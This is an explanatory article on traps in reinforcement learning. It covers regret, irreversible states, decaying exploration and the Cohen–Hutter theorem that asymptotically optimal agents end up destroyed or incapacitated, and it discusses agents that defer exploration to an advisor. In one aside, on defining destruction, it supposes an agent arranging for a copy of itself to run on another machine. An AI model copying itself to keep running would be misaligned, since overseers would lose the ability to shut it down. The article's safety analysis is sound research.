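# Traps in reinforcement learning: how exploration causes irreversible loss and how advisors help

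## What is a trap, and why can no learner be sure of avoiding an unknown one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. The agent usually starts out knowing little about its surroundings. It takes an action, sees what happens, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that have led to high rewards.

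Reinforcement learning agents need to make mistakes to learn, and most of the theory assumes they can recover from them. Sometimes they can't, as when a robot drives off a ledge and never gets to use what it learned. Researchers use the term "trap" for a situation from which the agent can't recover. An agent that knows nothing about a danger beforehand cannot be sure of avoiding it, however good its algorithm.

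### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kosoy (2019) uses the finite version in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about agents that can hand some of their decisions to an advisor. A finite MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent can see which state it is in but doesn't know the transition rule at the start.

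A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. "Always turn left" is a policy. A learning algorithm is also a policy, but its choices depend on everything the agent has seen so far.

Since an agent may run for a very long time, theorists often discount later rewards: they multiply a reward that lies $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The discounted total is

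$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n .$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum so that an agent earning 1 on every step has a total of 1. Roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter to the agent, which is 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma=0.999$. Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 means planning further and further ahead.

At every step the agent either exploits, taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or explores, trying another action because it might turn out better. An agent that explores too little can settle permanently on mediocre behavior, and one that explores too much wastes time on actions it has reason to think are poor. Regret is the standard measure of how well an agent balances the two.

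### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent forgoes by not knowing its world from the start. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines it over the first $T$ steps as

$$R_T(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

that is, the expected total of the best policy for that world minus the expected total of the agent's policy $\pi$. Both run from the same starting point. (Some papers compare the agent with an advisor instead of the best policy. The subtraction is the same.)

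Some regret is unavoidable, so theorists study how fast it grows. An agent that keeps losing a tenth of a point per step has a regret of 100 after 1,000 steps and 100,000 after a million. Its regret is linear, and its average loss per step never falls. If regret instead grows like the square root of time, it is about 32 after 1,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. This growth is sublinear, and the average loss per step falls from about 0.03 points to 0.001. Leike's thesis counts a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on every problem in the class.

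Such algorithms exist for a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and for many MDPs in which the learner can get from any state to any other. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) cites a guarantee of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $D$ is the diameter of the MDP, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. If there is a state with no way back, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

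Kosoy's version of regret uses the discounted total, so the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$. Because her totals lie between 0 and 1, sublinear regret means the difference between the best policy's total and the agent's shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Traps and recoverable errors

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces the agent's regret to grow at least linearly. The agent therefore cannot bring its average loss down to zero, whatever it does afterwards.

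To say which actions lead into traps, she starts from two standard quantities. The value $V(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect from state $s$. The action value $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ is the largest total that remains available if the agent takes action $a$ now and behaves perfectly ever after:

$$Q(s,a,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\gamma)\big],$$

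where $s'$ is the next state. (Kosoy attaches the reward to the state alone, and notes that the two conventions are equivalent.) Then she lets the horizon grow without limit and keeps the actions that come out on top:

$$Q^0(s,a)=\lim_{\gamma\to 1}Q(s,a,\gamma),\qquad \mathcal{A}^0(s)=\arg\max_{a}Q^0(s,a).$$

The set $\mathcal{A}^0(s)$ contains the actions that preserve long-run value. Any other action permanently loses some fraction of the reward the agent could have earned.

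Two robots illustrate the limit. Each earns 1 per step as long as it stays on its route. One takes a wrong turn, earns nothing for ten steps, and then returns to where it was. The other drives down a stairwell, breaks, and never earns anything again. The action value is $\gamma^{10}$ for the wrong turn and 0 for the stairwell.

| Discount factor | Action value, wrong turn | Steps of reward lost | Action value, stairwell | Steps of reward lost |
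|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | about 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

As the horizon grows, the loss from the wrong turn levels off at ten steps' worth of reward, a shrinking share of the robot's lifetime. In the limit its action value is 1, the same as staying on the route, so the wrong turn belongs to $\mathcal{A}^0$ even though it is a mistake, because the robot can recover from it. Entering the stairwell loses all the robot's future reward, and that loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Kosoy also uses a stricter set, the Blackwell optimal actions, which are best for every discount factor close enough to 1. This set excludes the wrong turn. To measure how much a nonfatal error can lose in a given MDP, she defines $\mathfrak{t}_M$, the steepest rate at which value changes with the discount factor. The loss is at most about $(1-\gamma)\,\mathfrak{t}_M$,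 which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

We take the limit instead of fixing a discount factor because an impatient agent can enter a trap on purpose. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while another gives 1 per step for ten steps and then 0 forever. The second has a normalized discounted value of $1-\gamma^{10}$, which exceeds the first's 0.5 whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.93. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would therefore choose the trap even if it knew its world perfectly. Leike's thesis makes the more general point that where recovery is impossible, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward may have linear regret, because it is short-sighted. This failure comes from the objective rather than from the agent's ignorance of its world.

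An action may lead to a trap only some of the time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery, less 1 point for every time step the trip takes. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th delivery.

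Under Kosoy's definition, even a single trip through the crowd falls outside $\mathcal{A}^0$, because it preserves only 99% of the long-run value. Any risk of ruin, however small, excludes an action if an alternative without that risk pays as well in the long run. If every available action carries some risk, $\mathcal{A}^0$ contains the least bad of them. Inside a trap, where all actions are equally hopeless, it contains all of them. The actions in $\mathcal{A}^0$ lose nothing *further*, but they are not always "safe" in the ordinary sense.

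Whether a state is a trap also depends on what the agent can do. The thesis *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of dropping a glass with only glue at hand. With a spare glass in the cupboard, the accident might be recoverable.

### Worlds with and without a way back

Theorists classify MDPs by how freely an agent can move between states. In a communicating MDP, for any two states there is some policy that leads from one to the other, so no state is a trap. An ergodic MDP is more restrictive, because the agent must be able to reach every state from every other under any policy. A weakly communicating MDP has a communicating set of states and may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The general case, which has none of these guarantees, is called a multichain MDP. The agent may be unable to move between some parts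 of it. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the best achievable average reward can differ from part to part.

A multichain MDP may contain traps, but it doesn't have to. In a two-state example from Bartlett and Tewari, the agent can stay in a state with reward slightly below 1 or try to move to a state with reward 1, from which it can never return. The move is irreversible, but it is also the right choice. A trap is a situation in which the agent can no longer reach the value it could have had.

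A world with no traps in the strict sense can still contain something as bad as one. A 10,000-step detour is recoverable by the limit definition, because the agent eventually gets back. But an agent that runs for 1,000 steps will stop before then, and one with a discount factor of 0.999 gives almost no weight to rewards that far away. The formal recoverability assumption in Leike's thesis accounts for this by requiring that the loss from behaving badly up to time $t$, and only then switching to the best policy, go to zero as $t$ grows. With a fixed discount factor, the horizon stays the same length, so the world would have to allow ever faster recovery, and even weakly communicating worlds fail to meet the requirement.

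Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), thought that most physical systems are not communicating, because they would break before any reasonable amount of exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter complain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only ergodic MDPs. They add, in a comparison that seems right, that an algorithm that assumes a way back may fail catastrophically when there is none, whereas one that assumes bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has some other shape.

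### Two worlds that look the same at the start

Suppose an agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and does not know which of two worlds it is in. In World A, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action $b$ sends the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does there. World B is the same except that the effects of $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

Kosoy uses this pair of worlds, but the idea is older. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has a version called HeavenHell, in which the first action determines whether everything afterward is good or bad, and Leike's thesis calculates the regret of each choice. The argument that no algorithm does well in both worlds goes as follows.

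1. Before its first action the agent has seen only the starting state, which looks the same in both worlds. Whatever its algorithm, then, the probability that it begins with $a$ is the same number in World A as in World B. Call it $p$.
2. In World A the best policy earns $T$ over $T$ steps. With probability $1-p$ the agent begins with $b$ and earns nothing at all. Its regret in World A is therefore at least $(1-p)T$. It can be more, since an agent that began well may still blunder later.
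3. In World B the best policy also earns $T$, and the agent earns nothing with probability $p$. Its regret there is at least $pT$.
4. The two regrets add up to at least $T$, so they cannot both be below $T/2$:

$$\max(R_A,R_B)\;\ge\;\max(1-p,\,p)\,T\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2}.$$

With $T=1{,}000$, an agent that tosses a fair coin has a regret of at least 500 in each world. An agent that leans towards $a$, with $p=0.9$, can reduce its regret in World A to 100, but its regret in World B is then at least 900. An agent that always starts with $a$ can have no regret in World A, but it loses all 1,000 points in World B. The coin toss gives the best guarantee available, but it is a poor one, because the agent ends up with either all the points or none. A longer life doesn't help. At $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the agent's regret is at least 500,000 in the worse of the two worlds.

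These steps apply however the algorithm works. More computing power or better statistics would help an agent get more out of its data, but at step one it has none. Immediately after step one the agent knows exactly which world it is in, so in a sense it learns as fast as possible, but if it chose wrongly, it can no longer use that knowledge.

The agent's ignorance is so damaging because it cannot undo the bad action. If the bad action instead lost the agent ten steps of reward and then returned it to the start, the agent would begin just as ignorant, but it would make the mistake once, lose 10 points, and avoid that action from then on. Its regret would be at most 10 in either world, for any $T$. Hutter similarly distinguishes problems in which the agent's output influences the world from problems in which it does not. A program that predicts the next symbol in a fixed sequence can be wrong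 today without making tomorrow's symbol harder to predict, and he expects good guarantees to hold for such passive problems.

Real dangers don't usually come in perfectly symmetrical pairs like the one in this example, and they often give some warning, as when an engine overheats before it seizes. The result therefore rules out only a *guarantee* covering every world the agent might be in. It does not predict that a given agent in a given world will fall into a trap. But a warning sign helps only an agent that already connects the sign with danger. For an agent that doesn't, we can easily build the pair again by putting a red light over the dead end in World A and over the good road in World B.

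A subtler objection is that regret is an unfair measure here. Hutter had some sympathy with this and suggested counting the wrong first choice as a single wrong decision, not as the loss of every later reward, because we shouldn't blame an agent too much for an error it had too little information to avoid. Such measures, including asymptotic optimality (eventually doing as well as is still possible), compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. This may well be a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but it is less helpful to anyone deciding whether to switch the agent on. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that such a measure counts an agent in the dead end as a success, since all its remaining actions are equally good. Their own regret compares the agent with an advisor from the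 same start. They give the analogy of a car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. In their example, the agent and the advisor diverge after the first step. If the advisor takes the good road and the agent does not, the agent's regret over 1,000 steps is 999.

### Heaven or Hell

In the two-world example, the agent has to gamble because both of its actions are untried. An agent with a familiar action cannot escape the gamble by sticking to it, because of what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any action the agent has not tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so avoiding it and trying it are both risky.

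Suppose, for example, that the familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and there is one untried action. In the Heaven world, the untried action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the Hell world, it leads to 0 forever. The agent takes the familiar action for $k$ steps and then tries the other one, with $k=T$ if it never does.

In the Heaven world, the agent loses half a point on each of those $k$ steps compared with going straight to Heaven, so its regret is $k/2$. In the Hell world, the best policy never takes the untried action, and the agent loses half a point on each of the $T-k$ steps after taking it, so its regret is $(T-k)/2$. The two regrets add up to $T/2$ for any $k$, so the larger must be at least $T/4$, which is 250 points for $T=1{,}000$.

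An agent that jumps at once loses 500 points if the world is Hell, and one that never jumps misses out on 500 if it is Heaven. Jumping halfway through makes the regret 250 in either world, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret but still linear in $T$. Choosing the moment at random can't lower it, because the regrets in the two worlds add up to $T/2$ for every jump time $k$, and so also on average. Waiting teaches the agent nothing about the jump, because every step on the safe road looks the same in both worlds.

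So the cautious agent also has linear regret. Its loss differs because nothing breaks and the agent could still change its policy, which may matter a great deal to someone who owns an expensive robot. But regret includes all the missed reward, whether caution or a trap caused the loss.

### Where the knowledge can come from

Together, the two arguments rule out trial and error as a way to learn about traps. An agent can test whether an untried action is fatal only by taking it, and if the action is fatal, the agent cannot try again. Any guarantee of sublinear regret therefore depends on information that the agent did not get by trying actions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own algorithm.

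Much of the literature supplies this information by assumption. One common assumption is that the MDP is communicating, which implies that no action is a trap. The other is that the agent's life is divided into episodes and the agent returns to the start after each one, so it can recover from every error. Kosoy notes a variant without resets, in which the damage from earlier episodes is taken as given, so a policy that has entered a trap can still score well. These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator that somebody can restart. Kosoy's examples of where they are not reasonable are spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, in cases where a simulation does not capture all the intricacies of the physical world. A good simulator also relies on outside knowledge, because somebody had to know where the dangers were in order to build them in.

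If the dangers are real and there is no reset, somebody has to give the agent knowledge of them. Some researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic, or that it has a fully safe policy to fall back on. Either assumption demands a lot of whoever writes the specification. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not in itself a strong assumption, since people already have it for any task a person can accomplish. The hard part is transferring it to the agent. People can write their knowledge down as a formal description of the world, or they can take part while the agent learns, for instance by making some of its decisions. She prefers the second, because what people know about dangers is often complex, difficult to formalise and partly intuitive.

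## What happens to an agent that goes on exploring in a world with traps?

An agent can explore without outside knowledge of the dangers around it. How long it lasts then depends on how often it acts at random, and even a little randomness can shorten that time considerably.

The simplest explorer, called an epsilon-greedy agent, takes a random action on a small, fixed share of steps and the action that looks best on the rest. Suppose that share is 1% and one of the four available actions is fatal. The agent then has a 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 chance of destroying itself on each step. It survives 1,000 steps with probability $0.9975^{1000}$, or about 8%. In a large group of such agents, about half are destroyed by step 277.

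With practice, the agent's estimates of the other three actions improve, but the danger stays the same. A rarer danger only delays the loss. If the fatal action is available on only one step in ten, the agent survives 1,000 steps with probability 78%, but 10,000 steps with probability 8% again.

### Exploring less and less

The obvious fix is to explore less as the agent gets older. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of a random action at step $t$, and one action in four is fatal, then

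$$P(\text{alive after } T \text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon_t}{4}\Big).$$

This product has a positive limit only if the probabilities $\varepsilon_t$ add up to a finite number, so exploration that fades too slowly still drives the product to zero.

| Chance of a random action at step $t$ | Random actions expected in 1,000 steps, if the agent lives | Alive after 1,000 steps | Alive after 1,000,000 steps | Alive forever |
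|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8% | practically 0 | 0 |
| $1/t$ | 7.5 | 15% | 2.6% | 0 |
| $1/t^2$ | 1.6 | 64% | 64% | 64% |

With the $1/t$ schedule, the expected number of random actions grows slowly, from 7.5 after a thousand steps to 14.4 after a million. But it grows without limit, so the agent's chance of survival goes to zero.

With the $1/t^2$ schedule, the agent makes an average of only 1.6 random moves over its lifetime and has a 64% chance of never randomly picking the fatal action. But it also has a 64% chance of never randomly picking the best action, even if nothing kills it first. A random move is as likely to pick one as the other, so any schedule that makes the agent less likely to pick the fatal action at random also makes it less likely to pick the best one. After step 1,000, the chance that the agent will ever explore again is below one in a thousand, so if it has settled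 on a mediocre action by then, it will almost certainly keep it.

The $1/t$ schedule also makes it hard to discover things that take several unfamiliar steps in a row, such as going through a door and then opening the cupboard behind it. An agent that decides independently at each step whether to explore makes random moves at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ with probability $1/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all $t$, so the agent can expect to make two random moves in a row only once in an infinite life. It therefore explores too little to find most rewards two steps off its path, though still enough to be killed by any danger one step off.

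### How the usual guarantees leave traps out

Standard algorithms explore in roughly these ways, and many have proofs that they perform well. Plaut and colleagues distinguish three assumptions that such proofs use to make every error recoverable.

One assumption is that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from the otherwise fatal action. An agent that explores on 1% of steps takes this action about once every 400 steps. If it loses ten steps' worth of reward each time it makes its way back, it loses about 2.5% of its total reward, and it can reduce this loss by exploring less.

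If somebody resets the agent after every 100-step episode, the agent still destroys itself in about 22% of episodes. But it loses at most 100 steps of reward each time, because the next episode starts with a working agent.

The remaining approach is to compare the agent at each step with the best policy available from its current state. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on its route for four steps, drives into a stairwell on the fifth, and earns nothing from then on. Its regret from the start is 996 over 1,000 steps. But after step 5, no policy can earn anything from the bottom of the stairwell, so the robot's shortfall is zero at every later step and its behavior is optimal by this test. Even if the first five steps are included, the mean shortfall in value over 1,000 steps is only about 0.005 with a discount factor of 0.99, and it keeps shrinking as the steps continue.

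When Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, they pointed out that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal there. They thought learning algorithms could not avoid this problem in worlds without a guaranteed way back. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 thesis, gives it as one reason researchers typically assume ergodic environments.

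To pass this test, a robot must explore so much that it gets wrecked. This is surprising because a wrecked robot can still pass, which makes the test sound too lenient to be worth much.

### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter wanted to define success for an agent that might be in any computable world, one whose behavior a computer program could reproduce. Such an agent may never see the same situation twice, so they dropped the Markov assumption and let everything depend on the full history of actions, observations and rewards. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the largest discounted value still achievable in world $\mu$ after that history, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the value the agent's policy $\pi$ will get. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the values are normalized to the same range.

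The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world $\mu$ of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average shortfall:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } T\to\infty .$$

(In worlds with an element of chance, the limits must hold with probability 1.)

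A slot machine with two levers shows the difference between the weak and strong standards. One lever pays out two times in three, the other one time in three. An agent that knows this but still pulls the worse lever on every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) meets the weak standard, because the fraction of steps on which it does so approaches zero. It fails the strong standard, because each of those pulls lowers its expected payout by as much as the one before.

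Even these standards are hard to reach. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic worlds, for any computable discounting rule. In one world, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" in long runs, because every long run lowers its value by a noticeable amount. So there is some length of run that it never plays again after a certain time. A second world is identical until then, but afterwards a run of that length unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never tries such a run, so it gets a value of 1/2 when at least 3/4 was available.

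With ordinary discounting, some policies meet the weak standard, but no program can compute them. If the discounting rule makes the agent look further ahead in proportion to its age, no policy meets the standard.

Agents that randomize can avoid the argument's conclusion because they can make long runs of "down" less and less likely without ever stopping them entirely. The standard examples of agents that explore enough are three agents, not all of which randomize.

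Thompson sampling repeatedly picks a hypothesis about the world at random, with probability equal to the agent's current credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with 1% credence that the stairwell leads to treasure therefore goes down the stairs after about one draw in a hundred. BayesExp normally does what looks best given its beliefs, but explores for a while only to learn whenever it expects to learn enough by doing so. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) classes BayesExp as weakly asymptotically optimal and Thompson sampling as optimal "in mean", which requires the *expected* shortfall to go to zero.

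Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It starts with some belief in every computable world, more in simple ones than in complicated ones. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, which are plans for the next $m$ steps chosen to teach it as much as possible. It measures what it would learn by how far its beliefs would shift. The probability of taking the next step of a given expedition is

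$$\rho=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot(\text{expected information gain})\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how curious the agent is. The cap on the left keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue, so it rarely completes long expeditions, but while there is still something to learn from one it always has some chance of completing it. This is what the agent with the $1/t$ coin lacked.

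Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration probability goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, whether or not they involve chance, as long as it doesn't keep becoming more far-sighted as it ages.

### Curiosity killed the cat

The following year, Cohen and Hutter (2020), who had helped build Inq, proved in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any asymptotically optimal agent, Inq included, ends up either destroyed or, in a special sense, incapacitated in a sufficiently difficult world. They later expanded the paper with Catt and added "or Incapacitated" to its title.

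Researchers already knew that algorithms built for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, so it is more striking that it leads to ruin too.

The theorem's one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and Hutter call No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, but not on nearly every step that matters to it.

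Most of the proof is in a lemma named Try Everything, which concerns situations that a program can recognize and routines that a program can carry out. If such a situation recurs forever, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every such routine from it, for any chosen number of steps, infinitely often.

To see why, imagine a robot that keeps returning to a lever it has pulled six times with no good result. Suppose, for contradiction, that it never pulls the lever again.

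1. Construct a second world that mimics the real one in every detail until the seventh pull. From then on, every reward in the second world is 1, whatever the robot does.
2. If a program can reproduce the real world and recognize a pull of the lever, a slightly longer program can reproduce the mimic. The mimic is therefore a computable world, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too.
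3. The robot never makes the seventh pull, so it sees exactly the same things in both worlds. Its choices depend only on what it sees, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the mimic, each time the robot stands at the lever, it is one pull away from a value of 1. Because of No Heaven, the value it actually gets stays some fixed distance below 1.
5. The robot returns to the lever infinitely often, so this shortfall keeps coming back and never shrinks to zero. The robot is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

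The argument works for any finite number of pulls, not just six, because however often the robot has pulled the lever, there is a computable world in which the next pull would have led to heaven. Cohen and Hutter use induction to extend the argument to routines of several steps. If the robot performs the first two steps of a three-step routine infinitely often but completes the routine only finitely often, then in some mimic world it is infinitely often one step away from heaven, and the same contradiction follows.

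An agent that keeps exploring in this way will eventually be destroyed. Suppose each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the roof down on the robot. The robot then has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 pulls and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Because it makes infinitely many pulls, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

Cohen and Hutter state the result for any event, good or bad. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation recurs forever, and a fixed routine started there, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. They prove that if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent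 gets destroyed".

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the lemma covers only situations that recur *regularly*, meaning in a positive fraction of all steps. Suppose the robot passes the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A strongly optimal robot would have to keep pulling it, but a weakly optimal one can ignore it forever, because those steps become a negligible fraction of all steps.

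### What "destroyed" and "incapacitated" cover

Cohen and Hutter leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. For skeptics who doubt that a formal definition exists, they playfully suggest describing the agent's history to a particular person at a terminal, asking whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, and accepting the answer. They also admit that borderline cases can be odd, since an agent that has arranged for a copy to run on another machine may not be gone when the original stops.

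"Incapacitated" means only that destruction has become inaccessible, which can happen without any harm to the robot. A robot moved to a building with no levers, stairs or other dangers counts as incapacitated, even if it goes on working well forever. So does a robot whose dangers shrink quickly enough. If the first pull of a lever is fatal with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on, the robot has a 29% chance of surviving infinitely many pulls. The probability that further pulls will destroy it eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, so its destruction is technically inaccessible as long as nothing else threatens it. Cohen and Hutter concede that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that don't amount to real incapacity.

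How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how likely such safe outcomes are. In a summary of the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, posted as a comment on Cohen's LessWrong post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Rohin Shah thought it rather unlikely that an agent would become physically unable to destroy itself, so he expected it to be destroyed. That seems right for a robot left alone in an ordinary city. It is less obvious for a robot whose owners keep removing hazards, though that robot is kept safe by its owners' knowledge.

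The theorem also puts no limit on how long disaster can take. "With probability 1" applies over an infinite lifetime, and the wait can be extremely long. Suppose the robot pulls the lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The robot is certain to be ruined eventually, but after a billion steps it is still about 98% likely to be intact, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to one half until roughly $10^{301}$ steps. The wait is short where traps are dense. In a small simulated grid where each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into one. The theorem alone is therefore weak evidence about how long a particular agent will last, but it is much stronger evidence that the standard is a bad design goal, because an agent that meets it never stops taking the risk.

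### How much rests on the premises

The result depends less on the No Heaven assumption than it might seem. The assumption is needed at step 4 of the lever argument, because a robot already getting nearly the maximum reward forever could find nothing better in the mimic world. It fails in some simple examples, including the robot that earned 1 on every step of its route. But an agent that earns the maximum today doesn't know that it will continue to. Cohen and Hutter consider what would happen if people decided to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and designed it to recognize that decision. The agent could then stop exploring, which they say would basically mean freezing its policy. They add that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without No Heaven, since Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything regardless.

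The requirement to succeed in *every* computable world matters far more. It includes contrived mimic worlds that no engineer would take seriously, such as one in which a lever does nothing for six pulls and grants paradise on the seventh. An asymptotically optimal agent has to perform well in that world, however improbable it is, so it has to keep pulling the lever.

A commenter on Cohen's post objected that the definition covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. In real life, he wrote, he knows that they won't, so he can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true world exists and that one could follow it, but said the commenter is only *pretty sure* the laws won't change. He argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still either forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it,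 or destroy itself.

Both of them have a point, and the two-world example from the start helps to show where each is right. Suppose the agent knows that the effects of an action in a given state never change. It can then rule out the mimic worlds and learn what the lever does from a reasonable number of pulls, instead of pulling it forever. This helps when each pull carries a risk of one in 1,000, but not when the action is certain to be fatal, because an agent that cannot rule out that an untried action leads to heaven must still try it once. To avoid that one try, the agent has to know something about that *particular* action, such as that driving off ledges is bad for robots.

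Cohen and Hutter worked with such a broad class of environments because they see the problem as fundamental. If the result held only for finite MDPs, they argue, one could expect the difficulty to go away in practice as AI advances, as one might expect of self-driving car crashes. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be constantly missing out on something wonderful.

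### After 2021

The theorem seems to have had little direct follow-up. Catt restates it in his thesis and adds that an incapacitated agent will "essentially" die. Other work is relevant to parts of the argument but does not overturn it.

*Exploration Unbound* (2024) gives a different argument for endless exploration. Its example has infinitely many actions and no upper limit on rewards, and an agent there is not optimal if it ever stops exploring or if it explores on every step. The paper conjectures that the best policy keeps exploring with a probability that never falls to zero. For one choice of parameters, that probability settles at one half. The example has no traps, so an agent loses only some reward by exploring. In the four-action world with one fatal action, an agent that explored on half its steps would have about a 26% chance of surviving ten steps.

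Some researchers still treat a lack of exploration as a defect to fix. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, an idealized agent that assigns some probability to every computable world and maximizes its expected reward. AIXI never learns to act optimally if its initial beliefs are badly chosen, so the paper suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. This is good advice if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, but if destruction remains possible, the added exploration makes AIXI the kind of agent that gets itself destroyed.

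In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell noted that very little theory exists for agents that get only one attempt in a non-communicating MDP, where they may be unable to return to a state they have left. The guarantee Plaut and colleagues proved a year later relies on an advisor, so it avoids the negative theorem without weakening it. Aryal, Azam and colleagues change the objective instead in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Their agent chooses the action with the best worst case among the hypotheses it admits. Their implementation handles only problems without states, so it doesn't yet test the approach on irreversible moves between states.

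### What to ask of an agent instead

If asymptotic optimality is a bad goal, something has to replace it, and much of the discussion under Cohen's post was about what. His own attitude was blunt: exploration isn't safe, so don't do it, and have a person or some trusted entity do it for you. (The paper's own proposal, an agent named Mentee, leaves its exploring to an advisor.)

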